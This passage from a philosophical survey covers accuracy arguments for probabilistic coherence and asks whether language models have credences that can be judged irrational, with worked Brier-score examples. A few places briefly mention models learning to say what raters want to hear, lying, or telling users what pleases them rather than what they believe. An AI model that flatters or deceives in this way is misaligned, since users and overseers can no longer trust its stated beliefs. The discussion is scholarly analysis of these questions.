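| 0.2 and 0.8 (the chances) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.320 |

The best repair therefore does not dominate her present credences, because it does worse than they do if the coin lands heads. In reply, Joyce gives up the idea that she should adopt the projection, and keeps only the claim that being dominated reveals a fault in her credences.

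The difference can be much larger. In an example Konek takes from this debate, Joshua knows that a coin's chance of heads is 0.2 but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. Projection moves both credences to 0.5, which lowers his penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Moving to 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails would lower it to 0.32 on average.

Konek adds that the projection could lead Joshua to a worse decision. One option pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another pays −1 for heads and 6 for tails. Joshua's credence in heads is 0.2, so he chooses the second option, but he would switch to the first if that credence were 0.5. If the chance of heads is 0.2, the second option pays 4.6 on average and the first pays 3.8. His credence in tails needs correcting, because a decision based on it alone would favour the first option. But the projection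 raises it only to 0.5, which is too low to change that choice.

Easwaran and Fitelson can still ask why being dominated is a fault when the evidence excludes every dominating rival. One answer is that the woman's credences never matched her evidence. If she knows that heads has a chance of 0.2, she also knows that tails has a chance of 0.8, so her credence of 0.7 in tails is too low. Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, considers a general version of this answer, which he tentatively attributes to Joyce. It holds that evidence constrains only whole sets of credences, never a single credence, and that the sets it allows are always coherent. This is convincing for a known chance, because the chance of tails follows by subtraction. It is less obvious for vaguer evidence, such as evidence that only requires one credence to be no higher than 0.1.

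Pettigrew replies by confining the dominance argument to a person's initial credences, those she has before acquiring any evidence. At that stage no evidence can exclude the dominating sets, so the objection does not arise. She should then update by conditional probability as she learns. To justify her present credences, she must name plausible initial credences, cite her evidence, and show that updating those credences on that evidence gives her present ones. Updating a coherent set in this way always gives another coherent set, so nobody can justify credences of 0.2 and 0.7.

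This reply preserves the conclusion but makes the argument longer. The argument now requires a separate defence of the updating rule and assumes that all evidence comes in a form that people can update on. It also depends on initial credences and a record of the evidence. A researcher's table of model answers contains neither, so she cannot use Pettigrew's procedure to decide which of two conflicting answers to keep.

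### Partial repair

People cannot be perfectly coherent, and a standard that only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent cannot distinguish slight incoherence from severe incoherence. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, describes this problem as especially pressing for the view that the probability axioms are norms of rationality. Measuring the degree of incoherence is meant to solve it. With the Brier score, a natural measure is the squared distance from the credences to their projection, which is also the largest gain that any replacement can guarantee.

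Reducing incoherence doesn't always reduce inaccuracy. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3. Lowering only the second number, to 0.2, reduces the sum from 1.2 to 1.1 but raises the penalty if A is false from 1.30 to 1.45. Lowering both numbers by 0.05, to 0.85 and 0.25, also reduces the sum to 1.1, but the penalty falls in both cases, from 0.10 to 0.085 if A is true and from 1.30 to 1.285 if A is false. The two revised pairs are equally incoherent, but only the second dominates the original.

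The second change works because it goes straight towards the projection. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that, for suitable pairs of measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For the Brier score, this follows from the geometry of the earlier proof. Let $p_t$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $p$ to its projection $p^*$. Its penalty at world $w$ is

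$$\|v_w-p^*\|^2+(1-t)^2\|p-p^*\|^2-2(1-t)(p-p^*)\cdot(v_w-p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $t$. The second shrinks as $t$ grows. The third, including its minus sign, is never negative, as the earlier proof established, and it does not grow either. So every further step towards the projection lowers the penalty in every world. Subtracting this expression from the penalty of $p$ gives a guaranteed gain of at least

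$$t(2-t)\,\|p-p^*\|^2$$

Going halfway therefore secures three quarters of the full guarantee. In the example, that is 0.015 of the possible 0.02.

This gives someone who can't reach coherence a reason to move towards it, but it compares only points on one path. It does not show that a less incoherent person is generally better off than a more incoherent one, who may still be more accurate. Konek notes that Staffel suggests the straight path only for cases where nothing else indicates that one credence needs more revision than another, which is not Joshua's situation.

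Babic raises a different problem in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021). Bayesian updating, the usual rule for learning from evidence, can make an incoherent person more incoherent, depending on which data she receives. If people are less rational the more incoherent they are, two people who start with the same credences and apply the same rule could end up unequally rational because they received different data. Babic concludes that comparing incoherent people's rationality in this way depends too much on luck. This problem doesn't affect De Bona and Staffel's result, which concerns a change made at a single time, before any new data arrive.

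### The cost of checking many claims

All these examples use two claims, and anyone can see whether two numbers sum to 1. Larger sets are harder to check because the number of worlds can double with each added claim. Twenty logically independent claims have 1,048,576 worlds, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. To test a set for coherence, a program has to determine whether any weighting of the worlds reproduces every probability in the set, including those of claims built from others with "and", "or" and "not".

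Shortcuts such as checking probabilities only in pairs can miss incoherence. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of "A and B differ in truth value", "B and C differ in truth value" and "A and C differ in truth value". Any two of these probabilities are coherent together, but all three are not. At most two of the claims can be true at once, so coherent probabilities for them can't sum to more than 2, and these sum to 2.7. The projection gives each claim 2/3, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.16.

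Every known method of testing coherence needs a very long search in some cases. If a model gives probability 1 to every claim on a list, its probabilities are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. A general test of coherence would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of truth values makes every formula in a set true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the length of the list would yield equally efficient methods for a huge class of other problems. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Many lists are still easy to check, including those that split into small unrelated groups.

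What, then, should an agent with limited time and memory do? A natural answer is that it should be as coherent as it can. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that this can be bad advice, because ways of thinking that make judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. One example concerns guessing which of two cities is larger. A person compares them on a series of cues, such as whether they have an airport, starting with the most reliable cue. Under a rule called "take the best", she stops at the first cue that favours one city. A more careful version stops only when one city is ahead by two cues. Suppose three cities score as follows:

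| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple rule ranks the cities consistently, with C above B and B above A. The careful rule ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, which cannot all be true. But it is less likely to err just because a city happens to do well on the top cue. With a higher stopping point, it approaches a plain count of the cues, which in many settings predicts about as well as linear regression.

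Thorstad's second reason for the conflict is that a person who uses several methods may get different answers from them. A shopper who usually relies on a remembered judgement about what her aunt would like, and only occasionally thinks it through again, may reverse that judgement without any new evidence, and the new judgement may be more accurate. A shopper who always applies one crude rule avoids the contradiction but keeps making the same mistake.

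These cases show how the conflict can arise but not how often it does, and Thorstad grants that measuring its effect over a lifetime of judgements might be intractable. They don't contradict the theorem, because dominance compares finished sets of credences, whereas Thorstad compares the processes that produce them. A process that yields more coherent answers may yield less accurate ones. Thorstad therefore thinks that a person who accepts some incoherence for the sake of accuracy may deserve no criticism, and may even deserve praise. Theorists who still want to require coherence must say how much accuracy they would give up for it.

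A researcher with a short list of model answers faces an easier choice than Thorstad's agents. She can leave the model as it is and project the answers afterwards, which takes some computing time but never raises the total Brier score. Thorstad's argument is stronger against changing the model itself to make its answers coherent, because the change could also alter how good the answers are.

### Whether dominance is a test of rationality

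Some critics reject the premise that it is irrational to have credences that a rival dominates. Greaves and Caie point out that dominance reasoning fails when a choice affects what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts their examples into a story about a mind reader who controls whether A is true. If you have credence 0.99 in A and 0.005 in not-A, he makes A true. If you have any other credences, he makes A false when your credence in A is above 0.5 and true otherwise.

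The special pair is incoherent, since it sums to 0.995, but it has a penalty of only 0.000125. The best coherent choice is 0.5 for both, with a penalty of 0.5. Someone who moved from the special pair to its projection would make A false and receive a penalty of about 1.97. The theorem still holds because it compares the two pairs with the truth value of A fixed, but here adopting the projection changes that value.

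Joyce and Pettigrew accept the exception and restrict the premise to cases where a person's credences do not influence the facts. Konek and Levinstein keep the premise for credences in general because they think credences should fit the world, while actions are meant to change it. Caie takes the example as a reason to give up the accuracy argument. The restriction makes no difference for most questions that researchers ask language models, such as who directed a film.

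A second criticism concerns what the comparison should include. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, considers people who have credences and also believe outright whatever they are confident enough of. A rival can dominate such a person's credences even though no rival dominates her credences and beliefs taken together.

For instance, suppose that she believes a claim at credence 0.9 or above and disbelieves it at 0.1 or below. Each correct belief or disbelief takes 0.1 off her penalty, and each wrong one adds 0.9. With 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A, she believes A and suspends judgement on not-A, so her total penalty is 0 if A is true and 2.20 if it is false. At the projection she would suspend judgement on both, for totals of 0.08 and 1.28. The projection is now worse if A is true, and no other pair of credences, together with the resulting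 beliefs, does better than hers in both worlds. This example works only because her credence in A is exactly at the threshold. At 0.92, she could move slightly towards coherence, keep her belief and improve in both worlds.

Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, questions which combinations of truth values should count as worlds. Suppose B is a complicated formula equivalent to not-A, but someone hasn't worked this out. As far as she can tell, A and B could both be true or both be false. If those two combinations count as worlds, the truth points are all four corners of the unit square, every pair of credences lies in their convex hull, and no other pair dominates the credences 0.9 and 0.3. The accuracy argument counts against her credences only if it excludes combinations that logic rules out, whether or not she could have known they were impossible.

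Dethier argues that ruling out such combinations as impossible, and so not the truth that her credences aim at, would also make it irrational to be unsure of some empirical facts. "All whales are mammals" is, on a common view, true in every possible world, although people had to learn it by observation. If only possible worlds count, a credence of 1 in that sentence is more accurate than any lower credence in every world, so someone who has never studied whales would be irrational to doubt it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this sentence from a logical truth, since both hold in every possible world, even though only the whale sentence requires empirical evidence. Dethier concludes that the argument needs a further premise about how people should respond to evidence, and so does not rest on accuracy alone.

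Several philosophers have proposed other lists. Pettigrew, developing an idea of Ian Hacking's, includes the worlds that a person has not ruled out, and Sinan Dogramaci makes the list depend on what she is in a position to know. Robbie Williams uses what might be true, in the sense of "it might be raining". On each proposal, a person can be rational without knowing every logical truth. But the score then measures closeness to some combinations that could never be true, and Dethier asks why that kind of accuracy should matter. A user who knows that B is equivalent to not-A can correct a model's answers without settling this question, because her knowledge already excludes the two extra corners.

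## The view that language models have credences

A user can correct a model's incoherent answers without asking whether the model has credences, but calling the model irrational requires that it have credences and that they ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some language models meet both requirements. They distinguish irrational things from arational ones, such as toasters, to which standards of rationality don't apply. A person who believes a contradiction is irrational because she falls short of a standard that does apply to her. Incoherent numbers are a reason to criticise a system only if such standards apply to it.

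### Truth as the standard of belief

The quickest argument that models have beliefs starts from their apparent knowledge. A model that reliably answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France seems to know the answer, and anyone who knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues object that a model might carry information without knowing it, just as snow does when people learn about the local wildlife from tracks in it.

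They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state a belief. They answer that it is the state's standard of correctness, since a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one, but someone who believes it does, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen.

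Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, adjusts the network to predict how existing text continues. According to Hofweber and colleagues, an internal state of a model with no further training works properly if it improves these predictions, whether or not what it represents is true. This applies even if the network contains a detailed picture of the world. A simple but false picture would work properly if it helped the network learn the text more efficiently than a true one would. They conclude that purely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

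Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help make answers truthful, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Perception might have the same effect, for example if a camera made the model's states respond to its surroundings. Training on text that developers chose for its truth might also have this effect. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

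Hofweber and colleagues admit that these connections to truth may be too loose. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera records only how things look. Rewarding answers that a program can check, such as sums, would avoid relying on a rater's opinion, but a program can't check the answers to most questions. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, and a model may learn to say what they like to hear. The argument therefore works only if training actually selects for truthfulness, and whether it does may differ from model to model.

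Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, dispute this argument about pre-trained models. They deny that we can infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. Training a model to predict text could likewise lead it to track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues can agree that true representations help with prediction, since they deny only that this makes truth the standard for those representations. But they need to explain why a model trained for prediction cannot have beliefs with truth as their standard, if humans have such beliefs even though evolution selected for reproduction.

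Beliefs and credences held to a standard of truth should also be coherent, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, and Joyce proved that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent, just as people ought to be.

The same model has learned from text full of contradictions, so inconsistent answers may be a failure to be coherent or a success in learning that text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these possibilities by training models on text whose coherence the researchers control. They report that in a companion experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and they count this largely as evidence that rational norms are effective. However, a model that had only learned how often each sentence occurs could show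 the same pattern.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

A network assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences are in propositions. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two through the question "Is it the case that $p$?" The probability of the answer "yes" is a first approximation to the credence in $p$, but it is too low, because a model can also agree by answering "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore collect all assenting answers in a set $AS$ and all dissenting answers in a set $DS$, and add up the probabilities in each. With $Q_p$ standing for the question about $p$, the two sums are

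$$as(p)=\sum_{s\in AS}P(s\mid Q_p)$$

$$ds(p)=\sum_{s\in DS}P(s\mid Q_p)$$

The probability of assent is still too low to be the credence, because a model may also avoid the question, for instance by answering that an AI cannot address such issues. The Minimal Assent Connection leaves these answers out and defines the credence as

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

For example, let $p$ be the proposition that Reno is further west than Los Angeles (it is), and let a model's answers have these probabilities:

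| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other assenting answers | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| Other dissenting answers | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.25 |

Assent has a total probability of 0.60 and dissent 0.15, so the credence in $p$ is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. For practical purposes, Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.50/0.62, or about 0.81.

Now the researcher asks whether it is the case that Reno is not further west than Los Angeles. If the probability of assent is 0.27 and that of dissent is 0.63, the credence in not-$p$ is 0.30, and the two credences sum to 1.1. The definition allows this. Hofweber and colleagues think that a rational believer would assent to not-$p$ as strongly as it dissents from $p$, but they treat this as a norm for credences and leave it out of the definition. The model's credences can therefore be incoherent, and the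 accuracy argument applies to them. Changing them from 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.75 and 0.25 would lower the Brier score by 0.005 whether or not Reno is further west.

### Does the probability of assent measure confidence?

The definition assigns credences to propositions, but a model receives sentences, and different sentences can express the same proposition. "Los Angeles is further east than Reno" expresses the same proposition as before, but a model might give it a ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The model would then have two credences in one proposition, unless the researcher had a reason to prefer one wording or a rule for combining the two ratios.

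A further problem is that "No" can express assent to a negative statement. If someone asks whether Reno is not further west than Los Angeles, "No" can mean "No, it isn't", which agrees with the negative statement, or "No, that's wrong", which rejects it. So the answers that count as assent can vary with the proposition. Hofweber and colleagues consider this possibility but see no plausible cases. If 0.21 of the 0.63 counted as dissent above comes from answers that agree, assent rises to 0.48 and dissent falls to 0.42. The credence in not-$p$ then goes from 0.30 to 0.53, and the sum of the two credences from 1.1 to 1.33. Counting only the first word cannot distinguish the two meanings, though reading longer answers often would. Tests of coherence rely heavily on negations, so some of the incoherence they find could come from misread answers.

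Leaving out evasive answers can also distort the credence. A model that evades the question with probability 0.98, answers yes with probability 0.015 and answers no with probability 0.005 is assigned a credence of 0.75, the same as a model that never evades and answers yes three times out of four. This is harmless if evasion is unrelated to what the model would otherwise have answered. But training may have taught a model to decline mainly where it would have answered yes, and then the few remaining answers would be misleading.

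Hofweber and colleagues also prefer to leave out answers that report the model's own confidence, because they want to check separately whether such reports match its credences. This can discard most of the evidence. If "It seems likely to me" has a probability of 0.96 and plain "yes" and "no" have 0.02 each, the credence is 0.5, although the answers that favour yes have a total probability of 0.98.

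The definition does not work for a model that lies. Hofweber and colleagues restrict it to "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and doubt that anyone can yet make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces. A lie is an assertion that goes against what the speaker believes, so to identify one, a researcher would need to know what the model believes apart from what it says.

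Even for an honest model, the probability of saying yes may differ from the strength of belief. Consider a person who is 70% confident of $p$, must answer yes or no, and gets a point if she is right. If she says yes with probability $q$, she can expect

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

points, so she should say yes every time. Training a model with this kind of reward would push its probability of assent towards 1 for any claim that is more likely true than false. Pre-training instead favours the frequency with which writers answer yes, which can be high for a popular myth. The ratio also depends on the temperature, even though changing the temperature leaves the network as it was.

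Hofweber and colleagues expect stronger beliefs to be harder to give up when there is contrary evidence. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model takes longer to abandon claims with higher ratios. If it didn't, the ratio would be the model's probability of giving a certain answer and a poor measure of its confidence.

### Four conditions on an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. An economist can learn a person's credences by paying her according to the Brier score of her reports, but a model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

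Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. This rules out representations too unreliable to help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the representation be reasonable given the training text, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe falsehoods. But reasonableness is much harder to test than accuracy. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any list of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with over 80% accuracy on simple factual statements fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negations.

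Coherence requires the representation to obey the probability axioms approximately, to treat paraphrases alike, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". This rules out features of the wording, such as whether a sentence contains "not", but not every alternative to belief, since a representation of what is true in some merely possible world would also be coherent.

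The third condition, uniformity, requires that a single method of decoding work for every subject, rather than separate indicators for cities, numbers and so on. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this condition as pragmatic, since separate indicators could still track the truth but would be of little use for finding out what a model believes about a new subject. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity, from a study in which the pattern of activations that separated true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements.

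Use requires the network to rely on the representation when it produces text, which rules out information that a probe can extract but the network does not use. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. Such tests are generally hard to interpret because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, and true beliefs can help it deceive as well as inform.

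If a model had a representation that met all four conditions, a researcher could find that the model says yes to a claim while representing it as false. The Minimal Assent Connection provides no way to find this. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has such a representation, but they think attributing beliefs to models would be far less useful if none did.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

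Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best, whatever kind of internal states it has. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point to coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running programs. Given a large task, such an agent breaks it into parts, changes several files, runs tests and revises its plan when a test fails. An observer can naturally explain the agent's next edit by what it believes the program contains and what it is trying to achieve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that attributing beliefs can also help predict what highly capable models do in the decision problems it tests.

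An agent's behaviour must vary with its degree of confidence to support attributing credences as well as plain beliefs. For example, an agent might be able to check an edit in one minute. If a missed error would waste $L$ minutes, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above $1/L$. An agent that checks when a missed error would waste ten minutes, but not when it would waste four, acts as if its credence in an error were between 0.1 and 0.25. If the same range predicted its other choices, an interpretationist would have a reason to attribute that credence, whatever the agent said when asked for a number.

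Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Users set the agents' goals, and an agent without lasting memory starts every session afresh. They think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to the models is that a slight change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a unified goal.

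One possible reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied outputs, and that the model does not always say what it believes.

Either reply would weaken the charge of incoherence. If each session is a separate agent, a model that assigns 0.9 to A in one session and 0.3 to not-A in another is like two people who disagree, and neither need be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar's baseline procedure, which uses a new session for every question, would then compare the credences of different agents. If the model instead says what pleases the user, its stated probabilities may be incoherent even if its credences are coherent.

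### An early experiment

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tried to produce coherent credences by training. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used small networks and an artificial language, with 200 names and two relation words that work like "less than" and "greater than". They trained 60 networks from scratch, each on 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors. Each author's opinions were consistent, but the authors disagreed with one another. To measure a credence, Betz and Richardson hid the relation word in a sentence and took the probability the network gave to that word.

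After pre-training, the credences in a sentence and its negation summed to about 1, but other tests showed incoherence. Credences often changed with the order of two earlier sentences, which should not matter. They also violated the multiplication rule, which requires the credence in one sentence times the credence in another given the first to be the same whichever sentence comes first. Each network then generated texts from sentences it already gave a high probability, and trained on those texts along with some of the original material. Over 300 rounds, both kinds of violation decreased, although the networks received no new facts.

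A network trained on text by consistent authors can still have inconsistent views. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, a related study, explains this by saying that networks in effect count votes sentence by sentence. Suppose three authors rank three items in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so nobody can consistently accept all three majority opinions.

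However, the vote shares are coherent, because giving each author's ranking a weight of 1/3 produces these probabilities. One of Betz and Richardson's other tests would still count them as a violation, because it requires the credence that A comes before C, here 1/3, to be at least the product of the credences in "A before B" and "B before C", here 4/9. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that this requirement is not a law of probability. Their finding that some networks broke transitivity in more than 15% of cases therefore does not measure incoherence, unlike the failures involving order and multiplication.

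### When incoherence counts against having credences

Betz and Richardson concluded that the pre-trained models of their day had no beliefs, because the models' output was incoherent and inconsistent. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the charge that such models have irrational credences. If a system must be largely coherent to have credences, gross incoherence is evidence that it has none, and cannot also be a fault in its credences. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition has the same consequence. They trace the idea to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that attributing any beliefs to a system requires some coherence.

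Hofweber and colleagues avoid the conflict by leaving coherence out of their definition of credence. But their ratio can be calculated for any system that assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no", including pre-trained models, which they say generally have no beliefs. They therefore cannot use the ratio to show that a model has credences to criticise, and have to rely on the argument about truth instead.

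On the view that coherence comes in degrees, the same mismatch can be a fault in one system's credences and evidence that another system has no credences. If a person's credences fit together on most subjects but she gives "A and B" a higher credence than A, it makes sense to say that she has credences and that one of them is faulty. If her answers about A never bore any relation to her answers about not-A, it would be unclear what we could learn about her opinion from either number. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a representation be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful, and they set no threshold.

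How far a model's probabilities for A and not-A are from summing to 1 does not show whether it has credences. If two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, their sum differs from 1 by a third on average. For the token probabilities that Li and colleagues collected from Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.293, only slightly smaller. This does not show that the token probabilities were arbitrary, since they need not be evenly spread. A small difference would not prove that the model has credences either, since uninformative numbers can be perfectly coherent. It would be more informative to check whether, across many claims, a model's probability for not-A falls as its probability for A rises.

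The same network's stated probabilities were less incoherent than its token probabilities, so the model might look coherent enough to have credences when measured one way but not the other. Someone who thinks it has credences could say that the token probabilities measure them poorly, and that this explains part of the incoherence. To attribute that part to the model instead, she would need evidence of its credences other than the disputed answers, for example from altering an internal representation or predicting the model's choices.

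## The view that language models have only context-dependent outputs

Every probability researchers get from a language model depends on things outside the network, including the wording of the question, the text before it and the method of choosing tokens. Sceptics about model credences think these influences could explain much of the incoherence without assuming that the model has faulty opinions. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They also argue that models may have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods may fail to measure these credences even if they exist.

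### What an attribution of confidence claims

"The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about a film, so it can't be shorthand for a claim about the next token. It might still describe a number that engineers have made useful to the public, without implying anything about the model's state of mind. Keeling and Street reject this reading because many of the researchers who make such claims say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. Those researchers distinguish honesty from calibration, which a model could achieve by imitating a calibrated person. If such claims are meant literally, they are all mistaken unless models have credences.

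A credence in this sense is a mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. A model's own reports are weak evidence of such states, because training teaches it to imitate people who report theirs. Keeling and Street think arguments from models' abilities are more promising. Some models can navigate a simulated space using text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but the models might instead be relying on statistical patterns in language.

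Successful probes provide further evidence, but they show only that the activations carry information about truth. If a system's desires happened to correlate with the facts, a probe could predict the facts from the desires. Also, a state that separates true statements from false ones need not come in degrees the way credences do.

### Settings that change the answer

A single stated probability is one of many the model could have produced. Keeling and Street allow that we might learn more by sampling repeatedly. If most of a hundred answers fell between 93% and 97%, the model might resemble a person with a credence of 0.95 who reports slightly different numbers on different days.

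How much a model's answers vary depends on settings the user chooses, including the temperature. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, only "yes" remains, and the model gives the same answer every time. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, has the same effect when that number is one.

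These settings can also make coherent numbers incoherent. Suppose claims A and B cannot both be true, and at temperature 1 the probability of "yes" is 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for "A or B". At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become 0.16, 0.16 and 0.69, so the first two sum to less than half of the third. It would be odd to say that changing a setting had made the model's opinions irrational.

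Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid these distortions by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens. But they find no reason to think that the frequencies would then reflect credences.

Using token probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling but requires a rule for getting from words to propositions. Keeling and Street reject three such rules, the last of which has the same form as the Minimal Assent Connection. They object that "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes to a claim just as "yes" and "no" do, so a rule that counts answers for their meaning can't ignore them. But if "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, the rule has to combine how likely the model is to produce each word with how much confidence the word expresses, and there is no obvious way to do that. Keeling and Street also raise the problem of paraphrases,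 and consider any rule tied to one wording arbitrary.

None of this proves that the readouts fail. We can reasonably trust an instrument before anyone has a theory of how it works, if independent instruments agree with it. This defence is currently weak for language models, because token probabilities and stated probabilities from the same network can differ as much as Li and colleagues found.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

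Keeling and Street allow that a better readout may be possible. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way a model turns probabilities into text is bound to make its answers to separate questions incoherent.

In his example, A and B again exclude each other, and a model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
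|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When asked about A, the model gives "30%" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other two answers 0.3. Greedy selection, which always picks the most likely answer, therefore outputs 30% for A. For B it outputs 40%. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", so that answer has a combined probability of 0.6 and is chosen over "70%". The three outputs are incoherent because the probability of "A or B" should be 30% + 40% = 70%.

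The averages do add up, as they always will. Writing $w_i$ for the weight of hypothesis $i$ and $p_i$ for its probabilities,

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i(A\lor B)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(A)+\sum_i w_i\,p_i(B)$$

because every hypothesis satisfies the addition axiom. Picking the likeliest answer has no such property, since a different hypothesis can win each time. Goldstein points out that a person unsure which hypothesis gives the objective chances would use the average as her credence.

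A strictly proper scoring rule rewards her for doing so. On these weights, A has a probability of 0.21, so the expected Brier penalty for reporting $x$ is

$$0.21(1-x)^2+0.79x^2=(x-0.21)^2+0.1659$$

The expected squared error is lowest at 0.21, and reporting 0.30 instead raises it by 0.0081. Predicting text is a different task. If writers only ever say 10%, 20% or 30%, "30%" is the best guess at what comes next, and "21%" is certain to be wrong.

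The likeliest answers are also accuracy-dominated, by the averages as well as by the projection (about 0.167, 0.267 and 0.433):

| World | Likeliest answers | Weighted average | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1.140 | 0.978 | 1.087 |
| B is true | 0.940 | 0.898 | 0.887 |
| Neither is true | 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.287 |

Goldstein uses the same numbers as prices for bets that pay $100. A model that buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, loses $40 whatever happens. He extends the argument to choices. If a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the option it started with.

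Drawing answers at random makes single answers worse. If the program draws separately for each of the three likelihood questions, the answers add up only about 17% of the time. But the mean of many draws approaches 21%, 25% and 46%, so a researcher can recover the coherent set by averaging repeated answers. This works only at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. At temperature 0.5, the means would be about 22%, 27% and 42%, which don't add up. In this example, the token probabilities contain a coherent set of probabilities that can't be seen from greedy selection.

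### Could training teach a model to report the average?

Goldstein assumes that token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that the answers to different questions fit together as if the model had first spread its probability over propositions. Actual models fall short of this. In one example of the reversal curse, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. Goldstein makes the assumption to show that even an ideal predictor would give incoherent answers. A model might avoid this incoherence by settling some answers first and making the rest consistent with them, but he expects this to make it worse at predicting text, which training discourages.

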